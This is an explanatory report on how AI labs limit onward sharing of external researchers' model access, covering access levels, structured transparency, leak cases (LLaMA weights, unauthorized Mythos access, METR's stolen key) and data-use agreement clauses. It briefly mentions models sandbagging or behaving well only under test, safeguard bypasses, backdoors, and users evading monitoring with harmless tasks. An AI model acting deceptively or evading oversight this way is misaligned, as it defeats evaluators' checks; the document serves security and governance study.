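# Controlling the onward sharing of frontier model access: data-use agreements, trusted execution environments and the copying they cannot stop

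## What does it mean to govern the flow of model access?

AI labs sometimes let outside researchers, including professional evaluators, academics and government institutes, study models that the public cannot use or examine public models more closely than customers can. Their tests can catch dangerous abilities that the lab's own staff missed, and governments and customers have more reason to believe a result that the lab did not produce itself. But a researcher may lend a password to a colleague, a thief may steal it, or somebody may use the model's answers to build a rival. Onward sharing means that access, or anything obtained through it, reaches someone the lab did not approve, whether or not anybody intended it. Labs try to limit this with contracts, narrow permissions and special hardware.

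In the ordinary case, a lab gives a researcher at an evaluation group a key to a model it has not released. The key is a long string of characters that her software sends with each question so that the lab's servers will answer. The lab wants her study done, but it does not want the key, the model's answers or the details she learns about the model to reach anyone else.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was in a similar position in June 2026. METR (2026) reported that, for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and its staff thought it reasonable that a lab should be able to share technical details with third parties "without this information being shared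 further". Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot exercise that began in February, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### What the key opens

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model works. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and code can run the model without asking for permission. The weights are also just a very large file, so they can be copied like any other file.

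A lab with a closed model usually keeps the weights on its own servers and offers an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the model and receive text in reply. Each researcher's requests carry a key that identifies her, so the lab can count them, restrict what she may ask for, and cancel the key when her study ends.

How much comes back varies a good deal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three access levels:

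- AL1 is black-box access. The researcher sends prompts and reads outputs, perhaps with the raw chain of thought, or from a version of the model without its safety training. As far as the model itself goes, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was of this kind. An evaluator can use it to find out whether a model failed at a dangerous task or merely refused it.
- AL2 is grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the internals. The researcher can see how probable the model rated each token (a word or piece of a word) in its output, and she can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on data of her own. For example, she might fine-tune it on harmful requests to see whether an ability that safety training had hidden comes back.
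- AL3 is white-box access. She can read and alter the activations, the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it works, and can use gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the result. With activations she could build a detector for a model that underperforms on purpose.

The levels also cover documents and time. An AL1 evaluator gets the model's standing instructions and at least 20 business days. An AL3 evaluator would get the lab's full internal test reports and more time.

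According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026. Evaluators have been asking for it. The evaluation group Apollo Research (2026) argued that outsiders need to look inside models because a deceptive model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only during the test. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a first round of assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the protocols, which include a secure on-site environment.

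A lab can give researchers white-box access without handing over the weights. An API can return activations just as it returns text, while the weights stay on the lab's servers. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* mentions two other arrangements: evaluators could run algorithms on a model's internals without being able to copy them, or inspect the weights in a secure room. A lab can therefore decide how much access to give separately from where to keep the weights, although deeper access gives researchers more information for reconstructing the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and that access to gradients and activations could help someone recover some of the weights.

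### The five parts of structured transparency

The vocabulary for this problem comes from research on privacy. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for letting information serve agreed uses without enabling other uses. It builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that people care less about keeping information locked up than about whether it flows appropriately. A patient, for example, wants her doctor but not her employer to see her records, and a lab similarly wants some people but not others to have access to its model.

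*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) later applied the framework to outside scrutiny of frontier models. Each of the framework's five parts identifies a different aspect of the case of the researcher and her key.

Input privacy is the ability to process information without gaining readable access to it. A postal service, for example, delivers a sealed letter without reading it. The researcher's study has two inputs, the lab's model weights and her own test questions. An API protects the weights, because she can use the model without seeing them. It doesn't protect her questions, which reach the lab's servers in readable form. Unless the lab has promised otherwise, its staff could study them or train the next model to do well on them.

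Output privacy means that the researcher can read her results without working out more about the input than the lab meant to show. It fails when token probabilities give away a model's architecture. The main technical tool is differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise to a result so that nobody can infer much about any single record behind it. This works well for a hospital publishing averages, but it fits the lab's problem poorly because the lab most wants to protect the model's general ability, which is what the researcher is there to measure.

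Input verification lets the recipient check where information came from and what it is. The researcher wants to know that the model she reaches with her key is the one the lab will release. The two can differ even when the lab acts in good faith. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the tested version no longer matches the one customers get. A lab could address this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, together with proof that the servers handling her requests are running those weights.

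Output verification is a check on the processing. If the lab declines to give the researcher the access she wants and offers to run her test itself, she needs some assurance that it ran her code unaltered and reported the number the code produced. Evaluators do rely on figures supplied by labs. METR could not get a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol from its own task suite, and it based its judgement of the model partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

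Flow governance is the part that matters most for onward sharing. Bluemke and colleagues define a flow as meeting this standard if every party with a legitimate concern about how the information should be used has guarantees that the flow will keep to the intended use. That includes control over who may modify the arrangement. Even if the other four parts are in order, somebody could later add five people to the researcher's key, switch on fine-tuning, or extend her access by a year. Flow governance determines who can make such changes and whose consent they need. The law has long had devices for this purpose. *Lessons from Our Privacy Opportunity*, from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, lists trusts, escrow and executors.

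In practice, researchers do much of the governing themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its rules. Only the staff evaluating a model can query it or see its answers, an internal server checks authorization on every request, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in the conversation know which model it is. These rules look sensible, but METR operates them and could change them. The lab that granted access is relying on METR's word and competence, which is a weaker guarantee than one the lab could enforce itself.

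### Governing by shared control

Trask and colleagues' preferred technical example of flow governance is secure multi-party computation, a family of methods that let several parties compute something together without any of them seeing the whole input. For example, two parties can split a model weight of 7 by counting modulo 101, where the numbers start again from 0 after 100. One party gets a random number, say 64. The other gets 44, because 64 + 44 = 108, which wraps round to 7. Someone who holds only the 64 knows nothing about the weight, because each possible weight matches exactly one value of the other share, and all those values are equally likely.

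The parties can also calculate with numbers split in this way. To add two hidden values, each party adds its own shares. To multiply them, the parties must also exchange messages. A model computes its answer through a very long series of additions and multiplications, plus some other operations that the parties can approximate. A lab and a government institute could therefore each hold one share of every weight and answer the researcher's question together, without ever reassembling the weights. Either could refuse her an answer without needing a court to enforce the refusal, because the calculation requires both parties.

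This is the purest form of flow governance, but it has two large drawbacks. First, the lab made the weights, so shared control binds it only if it deletes its own complete copy. The method therefore suits a model that several parties own jointly better than a commercial model lent to a researcher. Second, the parties must exchange an enormous volume of messages. Charnock and colleagues, writing about privacy-preserving tools in general, judged that such tools would probably have to become more efficient on large computations before anyone could deploy them reliably at scale.

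### The copy problem and its relatives

Trask and colleagues trace most of the difficulty to what they call the copy problem. Once a recipient has a piece of information, the sender has no technical means of controlling what the recipient does with it, though the sender may still have legal rights. OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient*, which is about publishers whose text AI developers have taken for training, explains that the owner then cannot see how the copy is used, verify that the holder is complying with any terms, or withdraw it. A lab that had sent its weights to a researcher would be in the same position.

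API access solves the copy problem for a model's weights, which probably makes it the most useful single measure a lab can take, but whatever passes through the API can still be copied. Bluemke and colleagues therefore claimed too much when they wrote in 2023 that API access "solves the copy and bundling problems", since the owner shares only what the evaluation requires and can withdraw access later. The API key itself can be copied. METR (2026) ranks keys to non-public models in the same class of sensitivity as those models' outputs, and disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models that March. A lab can cancel a key, which stops every copy of it from working at once, but it has no such way to disable copies of a transcript. With enough transcripts, somebody can train another model to similar abilities, a technique called distillation.

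The bundling problem is that the information someone needs often comes attached to other information. Bluemke and colleagues use the example of a driver's licence. A barman needs to know only that a customer is old enough to drink, but her licence also shows him her height and eye colour. She cannot present her date of birth alone, because without the photograph it proves nothing. The researcher constantly faces the same problem. To learn whether a low score reflects inability, she asks for the raw chain of thought, which may also show a good deal about how the lab trained the model. Token probabilities would make her estimates more precise, but they also contain clues to the model's architecture. Denials can also reveal information. METR's confidentiality rules warn staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to some model, since a listener who hears enough denials can work out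 the rest by elimination.

So an API gives the lab finer control over what goes into the bundle, but it does not eliminate bundling either. The lab still has to decide, for each study, how much extra to let through.

Some accounts add an edit problem, in which whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. For example, a lab might give the researcher a tamer model than the one it plans to sell. This threatens the researcher more than the lab and has little direct connection to onward sharing. It matters here because the obvious remedy, showing her more of the system so that she can check it, also gives her more to pass on.

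A trusted overseer could watch the researcher's session, read what she takes away and confirm that the lab served the right model. But the overseer would then know what the researcher knows, and perhaps what the lab knows too, and could misuse either. This is the recursive oversight problem, which OpenMined's *Limitations of Information Flows* calls the recursive enforcement problem. Outside evaluation of AI already has this problem. People who do not trust labs to grade their own models want METR to evaluate them, and as a result METR has handled the internal models of four competing companies. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several labs could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

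The framework's list of problems differs between versions of *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, which first appeared in 2020 with five authors and has nine in a revised version. The Centre for the Governance of AI's page carries the early abstract, which names copying, bundling and recursive oversight, and calls the barriers "less fundamental than they often appear". The revised abstract treats copying as the root problem, amplified by bundling, editing and recursive enforcement, and states that the copy problem "is not solvable".

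The change is mostly in emphasis. Trask and colleagues hold that digital tools, combined with social and legal measures, can reduce the harm from copying but will never fully solve the problem, and that perhaps nobody should want to solve it. The tools can, however, reduce what anyone has to share. For a lab, this means worrying less about how to control a copy after it has left and more about what has to leave at all.

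### Who sets the rules

Proposals for controlling access rely mainly on two tools. A data-use agreement is a contract that states who may use the shared material, for what purpose, and what they may pass on. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer that shields its code and data even from the machine's operator.

The framework treats enclaves as tools for input privacy, not as a harder form of flow governance than contracts. Trask and colleagues list them alongside several kinds of encryption, as do Bluemke and colleagues. The Open University's *Structured Transparency* advises system designers to start from the need for input privacy and regard an enclave as one possible way to get it. An enclave hides its contents, but whether it also governs anything depends on the program inside it and on who has the authority to replace that program. If the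 lab can load new software whenever it likes, the researcher has only the lab's good intentions to protect her test questions. If she can load whatever she likes, the lab has no guarantee about its weights, since her program could write them out. The enclave becomes an instrument of flow governance once the two of them have agreed on the rules and neither can change them alone.

Trask and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the rules for a flow are good, and address only how to enforce a flow that somebody wants. They acknowledge that a company could use the same tools to manipulate its users with perfectly encrypted data, and that one always has to ask for whom a flow is ideal. The definition of flow governance has the same gap. It calls for guarantees to every party with a legitimate concern about how the information is used, but includes no test for who counts as one. In the researcher's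 case, she and the lab obviously do. The people who will live with the model once it is released have a fair claim too, but they are not party to the contract.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the agreement that barred it from sharing OpenAI's confidential information also required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve its public write-up. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But it told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

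## What can a researcher pass on, and what has already leaked?

A researcher with access to a frontier model could pass on up to five things. She might have the weights, and she almost certainly has a credential, such as an API key or a password. Her experiments produce outputs and, if she can fine-tune the model, may also produce a modified version of it. She also learns something about how the lab built the model.

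How much a leak matters depends largely on which of these got out. The lab will want to know whether it can revoke what leaked, whether the recipient needs the lab's servers to use it, and whether anyone at the lab would notice. Roughly, the answers are:

| What leaks | Can the lab revoke it? | Does the recipient need the lab's servers? | Would the lab notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | No, only suitable hardware and code | Perhaps during a transfer from its own servers; otherwise only if somebody publishes them |
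| Credentials | Yes | Yes | Only if the use looks unusual |
| Outputs | No | No | Rarely |
| Modified version on the lab's servers | Yes, by deleting it | Yes | Only if the use looks unusual |
| Modified version on the recipient's machine | No | No | Only if somebody publishes it |
| Know-how | No | No | Hardly ever |

Weights are the most serious loss, since whoever has them has the whole model permanently. The largest version of LLaMA, which Meta shared with researchers in 2023, has 65 billion parameters, or separate weights, according to the news article *Runaway LLaMA*. At two bytes each, a common storage format, they take up 130 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive. Today's frontier models are presumably much larger, and a lab that monitors its outgoing traffic has some chance of catching a transfer of that size. But if someone outside the lab copies weights they already have,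 this monitoring can't detect it, because nothing crosses the lab's network.

A credential is easier to deal with, because it is useless without the servers behind it. Anthropic showed in June 2026 how quickly a lab can withdraw access to a model it hosts, though the reason was not a leak. Amazon had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's newest model, and a source familiar with the company said Anthropic was given 90 minutes to pull it, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The Commerce Department then used export controls to bar Anthropic from distributing the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic switched off its Mythos-class models worldwide, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*. But some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept their access to an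 older preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic could not have cut off testers who held the weights.

The lab can't cancel a shared key until it knows the key has been shared, and the key doesn't show who is typing. If a researcher lends hers to a colleague down the corridor who asks similar questions at a similar rate, the traffic looks much the same.

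A researcher is most likely to pass on outputs, since publishing results is part of her job. Outputs remain useful without the lab's servers, and a large enough collection can be used to train another model through distillation. Some outputs lose their value if the lab reacts. For example, if she finds a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards and it spreads, the lab can't recall it, but it can retrain the model or add a filter so that the prompt stops working. This wouldn't help against somebody using the prompt on a stolen copy of the weights, because the lab would not be running that copy.

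How a researcher can share a modified model depends on where it is stored. If she fine-tuned it through an API, the new version is on the lab's servers, and she can give others access only by sharing a credential. If she had the weights, she can hand over the modified model itself, perhaps with its safety training removed, to someone who knows nothing about fine-tuning. She could also share just the fine-tuning data, which anyone with the original weights or permission to fine-tune the model could use to repeat the modification.

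Know-how is hardest to control because a lab can't make people forget what they have learned. METR sorts the data it handles into four classes of sensitivity. Keys to non-public models are in the third class, while information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents is in the fourth and highest. METR does not explain why keys rank lower, but the order makes sense because a lab can cancel a key.

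### How one group of experts rates the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, has tried to work out which kinds of access create which dangers. Its framework, published in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), is based mainly on three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The workshops and individual consultations involved 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier labs. The framework covers access to closed models for evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not for government regulators.

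The framework has seven categories of risk, and the experts sorted them by what goes wrong, not by what leaks. An eighth, weaponisation, is a possible result of the other seven. The Access–Risk Matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are the ratings for the three kinds that bear most directly on a researcher's work:

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Changing internals |
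|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: somebody gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction: somebody learns enough about the lab's methods to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation: somebody alters the model so that it misbehaves | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass: somebody gets round the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
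| Weaponisation: somebody uses the model to do real harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise: an attacker gets hold of a researcher's credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence: access outlasts the approved period and somebody exploits it | Medium | Not applicable | High |

A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, so an attack would be significantly harder without it. Medium means the access helps meaningfully, and low means its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings describe how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker, not how often attacks happen.

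Hurel and colleagues conclude that no kind of access is free of risk. They rate even querying a medium risk for theft, because a researcher who can only ask the model questions could help somebody distil it. They consider changing internals the riskiest kind of access overall, although much of that risk is sabotage. For example, an attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which would affect everyone who used the model afterwards. Sabotage doesn't require sharing anything, so the ratings for theft, reconstruction and credentials are more informative about onward sharing.

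Some of the ratings combine kinds of access that a lab could grant separately. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and its high rating for theft reflects the risk of someone stealing the weights. A researcher who receives only activations poses a smaller risk than that rating suggests. Access persistence should probably apply to reading internals too, because a lab could easily forget to close a researcher's read access when her project ends, just as it could forget to cancel her key.

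Of the several other kinds of access in the full matrix, only access to training data is rated high for capability reconstruction, because data pipelines and training methods are in effect the blueprint for a model. A lab could therefore reveal a great deal about how to build a rival model by showing a researcher the right documents, even if it gave her no access to internals.

All of these ratings are expert judgements, informed by research and public incidents. Nobody measured how often any of the attacks succeeds, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "indicative rather than conclusive". Google supported the project, and a lab may have an interest in making outside access look dangerous. However, Hurel and colleagues generally argue for more access under better controls, and state that their views are not necessarily Google's.

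A bigger weakness is that few of the real incidents the report uses to illustrate each risk involve outside researchers. For model theft, it cites OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models through automated queries. For capability reconstruction, the main example is a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. For manipulation, it is WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned an openly available model on data about malware. None of the developers in these cases had given anyone special access for a study. Of the report's main examples, only LLaMA clearly began with a lab giving a model to outside researchers.

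### LLaMA: weights in the hands of approved researchers

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations. They had to request access and agree to a noncommercial licence, and Meta said it would approve them case by case, as CyberScoop reported. Approved researchers could download the weights. LLaMA was a strong model for its time, and according to *Runaway LLaMA* it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in one set of tests.

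About a week later, somebody posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan. People put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and models, and one user proposed adding the download link to the GitHub page of Meta's research group. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other. Anyone who downloads the file can become a new source for others, so there was no single host that Meta could have asked to delete it.

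In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, a company acting for Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to remove one repository, or project folder. The company's representative had looked at some of the repository's forks, the copies that other users had made, and believed that all or most of them infringed in the same way. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. That was quite effective for a single letter, but it arrived more than two weeks after the leak and covered only GitHub, not the torrent or the copies that people had already saved.

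In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the LLaMA leak had been predictable (US Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track the model since. They also asked whether it had considered offering an API, or a restricted environment on its own machines, instead of a download. By then other people had built on the model. The senators mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had made from LLaMA and soon took down because it gave false and troubling answers. Taking Alpaca down did not stop anyone else from using LLaMA to build another chatbot.

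The public release was a deliberate act of onward sharing. Hurel and colleagues classify the episode as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors and inadequate protections, but that doesn't really fit, because Meta intended approved researchers to have the weights and whoever posted the link did so on purpose. The accounts do not identify that person, who might have been an approved researcher or somebody who got the files from one. Meta could refuse new applicants and ask websites to remove copies, but it could not revoke the model. The approval process and the licence failed, and there was no technical control behind them to stop one person who decided to break the rules.

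Meta said it would not give up its open approach to AI research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023).

### Claude Mythos Preview: a contractor's access

Anthropic was far more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It announced the model on 7 April 2026, kept the weights, and gave access only to companies and other organisations, about 40 or 50 depending on the account, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems.

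Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had been using it regularly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, who also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

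A contractor appears in all the fuller accounts. According to the passages of Bloomberg's report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, this person had permission to use Anthropic models and related software because of contract work evaluating them. The group combined that access with a guess about where to find Mythos, based on details about Anthropic's systems exposed in an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that helps labs train their models. Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives much the same account.

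Accounts differ on how the group got in. Bloomberg's source described a contractor using their own access, whereas SiliconANGLE wrote that the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor. Neither account establishes whether the others in the group used the contractor's login or found another way in. Bloomberg's source also said that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, a claim Anthropic did not confirm. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a state security bulletin, put the number of unauthorised users at three, citing open-source reporting.

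Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems used by outside companies that work for Anthropic. It had found no sign of a breach beyond that environment or of any compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The wording suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the problem from Bloomberg, though it did not say so. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group still had access. Anthropic had revoked it by 28 April, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

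If Bloomberg's account is right, this was deliberate onward sharing. A contractor with legitimate access to some of Anthropic's models used it to reach another one, Mythos, and let other people in. If somebody took the contractor's credentials without permission, it was theft, but the reports give little reason to think that happened. The control on which models each person could use apparently failed first. Permission to evaluate some models should not have been enough to open Mythos, even for someone who had worked out where it was. Monitoring seems to have failed too. To keep Anthropic from noticing them, the users avoided cybersecurity questions and gave the model harmless jobs such as building simple websites, which a filter for dangerous requests has little chance of catching.

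The Mercor breach also leaked a detail about how a lab organises its systems. The detail gave no access on its own, but it was very useful to people who already had a credential.

Anthropic had kept the weights, so it could end the access, which Meta never managed to do with LLaMA. It could not retrieve any answers the users had saved, although simple websites presumably mattered little. If the same people had spent two weeks collecting working attacks on common software, cancelling their access would not have recovered those attacks.

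David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. If 2,000 people have access and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 per cent. With 20 people it would be about 2 per cent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but adding people raises the chance of a leak for any small risk per person. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but that doesn't follow, because the forum members started with a contractor's access and a foreign government may or may not have had anything similar.

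### METR: a stolen key and an exposed database

METR's two incidents in 2026 were smaller, but they are unusually informative because METR described its own mistakes. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, which was meant to be reachable from the internet only by people who logged in. The researcher had left an AI to write most of the server's software, and it contained a flaw that silently disabled the login check. For several days, anyone on the internet could access the server, which held a key to METR's account for public models.

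An attacker found the server, took the key and used it for three weeks. The usage would have cost about $600,000 at normal prices, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free. The researcher had no access to sensitive models or data, and METR believes the attacker got nothing beyond the key.

Nobody noticed the $600,000 of extra usage. METR explained that its evaluations routinely consume huge amounts of text and produce many strange errors, so staff had become used to both. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone when requests were hitting usage limits, and at the time there was no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. Free access helps evaluators do their work, but it also meant that METR received no bill, which is one of the most common ways to discover theft.

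Carelessness made this theft possible. METR cancelled the key once it realised that the extra usage did not come from an evaluation. It also replaced the other credentials on the server and told the AI company concerned. The server's login check, the rules about keeping METR's credentials on personal machines, and the monitoring of usage had all failed. METR has since tightened its rules on where staff may keep credentials, introduced security reviews for public applications, and added spending alerts where it can. The same failure with a more powerful key would have been much worse. METR's confidentiality rules limited the damage by withholding sensitive access from staff who don't need it.

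The second incident could have exposed model outputs. In early May somebody warned METR that attackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers probed its public websites and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries through a public website for viewing transcripts. Visitors were supposed to see only published data, but a bug could have let them reach unpublished results too. METR had also mistakenly put some outputs from sensitive models in the database, which should have contained nothing sensitive.

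The attackers had tested that part of the website in passing. METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug or read any non-public data, and it considers this highly unlikely. They would have had to exploit the bug, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without causing a single error message. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid them a reward.

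The exposure was therefore an accident caused by two separate errors. A bug opened the database, and somebody had already put the wrong data in it. After the warning, METR shut down nearly all its public services, including the vulnerable query service, but put that service back online a few days later without noticing the bug. It later took the service offline again, but if an attacker had copied the transcripts, neither METR nor the labs could have got them back. METR now runs its public applications on systems separate from its internal ones.

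### Why nobody knows how often access leaks

These cases became public in different ways. The person who leaked LLaMA announced it on a message board. Somebody who knew about the Mythos group talked to Bloomberg. METR voluntarily published its account on 31 August, five months after its key was stolen. It showed the account to several AI companies first, which led to minor wording changes. If any of these sources had kept quiet, the public might not know about that incident.

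Nobody can calculate a leak rate from this evidence, because the number of leaks and the number of people who had access are both unknown. Hurel and colleagues found that public disclosure of incidents remains limited and that there is no comprehensive system for reporting them. Labs also seldom publish how many outsiders can use their unreleased models. The senators had to ask Meta how many researchers it had approved for LLaMA, and Lindner's figure of "thousands" for Mythos was a guess.

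The known cases are probably not typical, because some leaks are much easier to discover than others. A torrent of model weights is public, and heavy use of a stolen key eventually shows up in usage records. But a researcher who gives a friend a folder of transcripts, or describes an unreleased model's architecture in conversation, leaves nothing for the lab to find. Leaks of outputs and know-how could therefore be more common than leaks of weights and credentials, yet rarely be discovered.

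## How far can a data-use agreement stop onward sharing?

A lab can't see a researcher give a folder of transcripts to a friend, but it can make her promise not to, normally through a data-use agreement. Labs are fairly new to these contracts, but medical researchers in the United States have worked under them for about two decades, so there is much better evidence from health data of what the agreements achieve.

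The US health-privacy rules let a hospital or insurer share a "limited data set", patient records without names, telephone numbers and 14 other kinds of direct identifier. The recipient must first sign a data-use agreement. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), lists what that agreement must contain. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a longer and stricter contract for the human genetic data in its restricted repositories. The parties are NIH, the project's lead scientist and her institution.

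### The clauses, and what they would mean for a model

**Named users.** The privacy rule requires the agreement to establish who may use or receive the data. NIH more specifically limits approved users to the scientist in charge, the senior people she names in her application, her institution's IT director, and any trainees, employees or contractors they directly oversee. A collaborator at another university has to apply separately. For model access, the equivalent is a list of individuals, each with their own credential. If the contract granted access to "the evaluation group", nobody could be sure whether a visiting student was allowed to use the key.

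**Permitted purpose.** An applicant for NIH data describes her project in a paragraph or two. NIH approves the data for that project only, for one year at a time, so she needs a new approval for a new question even if the file is already on her computer. NIH also publishes her name and description, so other scientists can compare what she proposed with what she did. A lab could similarly name the model, the tests and the end date in its agreement. Hurel and colleagues recommend contractual controls that include expiry clauses, termination procedures and a search for dormant evaluation accounts.

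Permitted purposes are harder to define for a model than for a genome. Hurel and colleagues want a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging of data during an evaluation, but an evaluator has to save the model's answers to support her findings. She could use the same ten thousand saved answers to count failures or to train another model. A workable clause would therefore forbid training on the answers and limit how many she keeps and for how long.

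**No further disclosure.** NIH users may not sell the data, or give it to anyone outside the approved request without written permission. A scientist who moves to another university must close her project and apply again from there. The ban also covers "data derivatives". NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) includes among these any generative AI model trained on controlled data. Researchers may share such a model only with approved collaborators and may not keep it after the project closes. An AI lab needs the same rule for fine-tuned versions of its model and for anything trained on the model's outputs. Otherwise a researcher who promised not to share transcripts could still share a model distilled from them.

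Both health agreements also forbid recipients to work out who the patients are. An equivalent rule for a model would ban reconstructing its weights or architecture from the token probabilities and activations that a researcher receives for other purposes.

Under the privacy rule, a recipient must ensure that any agents to whom it gives the data agree to the same restrictions. NIH expects a scientist who hires a contractor, for example to clean the data, to include NIH's terms in the contractor's contract. An evaluator's agents might include a cloud company that stores her transcripts, freelance experts who grade the answers, and a second AI model that grades them automatically. If a rival lab runs the grading model, the evaluator is sending one lab's unreleased outputs to its competitor. NIH already treats the equivalent in genetics, typing controlled data into a public AI tool, as a forbidden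 transfer.

**Safeguards.** The privacy rule requires only "appropriate" safeguards, while NIH refers users to a detailed security standard and expects the IT director to have the authority to enforce it. Hurel and colleagues suggest that labs and evaluators agree on joint security standards, and that the evaluator pass a security assessment before receiving any access. An assessment is more useful than a promise because an evaluator may wrongly believe its systems are secure.

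**Breach reporting.** A recipient of a limited data set must report any unauthorised use it becomes aware of, but has no fixed deadline. NIH requires notice within 24 hours of somebody identifying the incident, and then allows three business days for a detailed written report. Hurel and colleagues also want contracts to require breach notices. They would add a duty that genetics doesn't need, which is for an evaluator who discovers a dangerous capability to tell the lab within a set number of hours. Deadlines are most valuable for credentials, because a lab can cancel them as soon as it hears about a theft. But a deadline only starts to run when somebody notices the breach. An attacker used METR's stolen key for three weeks without anyone at METR knowing, so a 24-hour rule would have done little to help.

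**Deletion.** The privacy rule doesn't require the agreement to include a deletion clause. NIH requires users to destroy all copies and derivatives, including those in cloud storage, when the project closes. The institution may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum needed to satisfy the law, its own record-keeping policy or a journal, but it may use that copy only to support the findings, not to answer new questions. Evaluators would want a similar exception in case a lab later disputed their results. For a model, the deletion list would include keys, transcripts, fine-tuning data and modified versions, along with their backups, but it couldn't include what the researcher remembers.

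### People who never signed

A contract binds the people and institutions that sign it. If a researcher breaks a data-use agreement, the lab can sue her, and also her institution if it signed. If she gave transcripts to a friend, the lab generally can't sue him for breach of contract, because he didn't sign the agreement.

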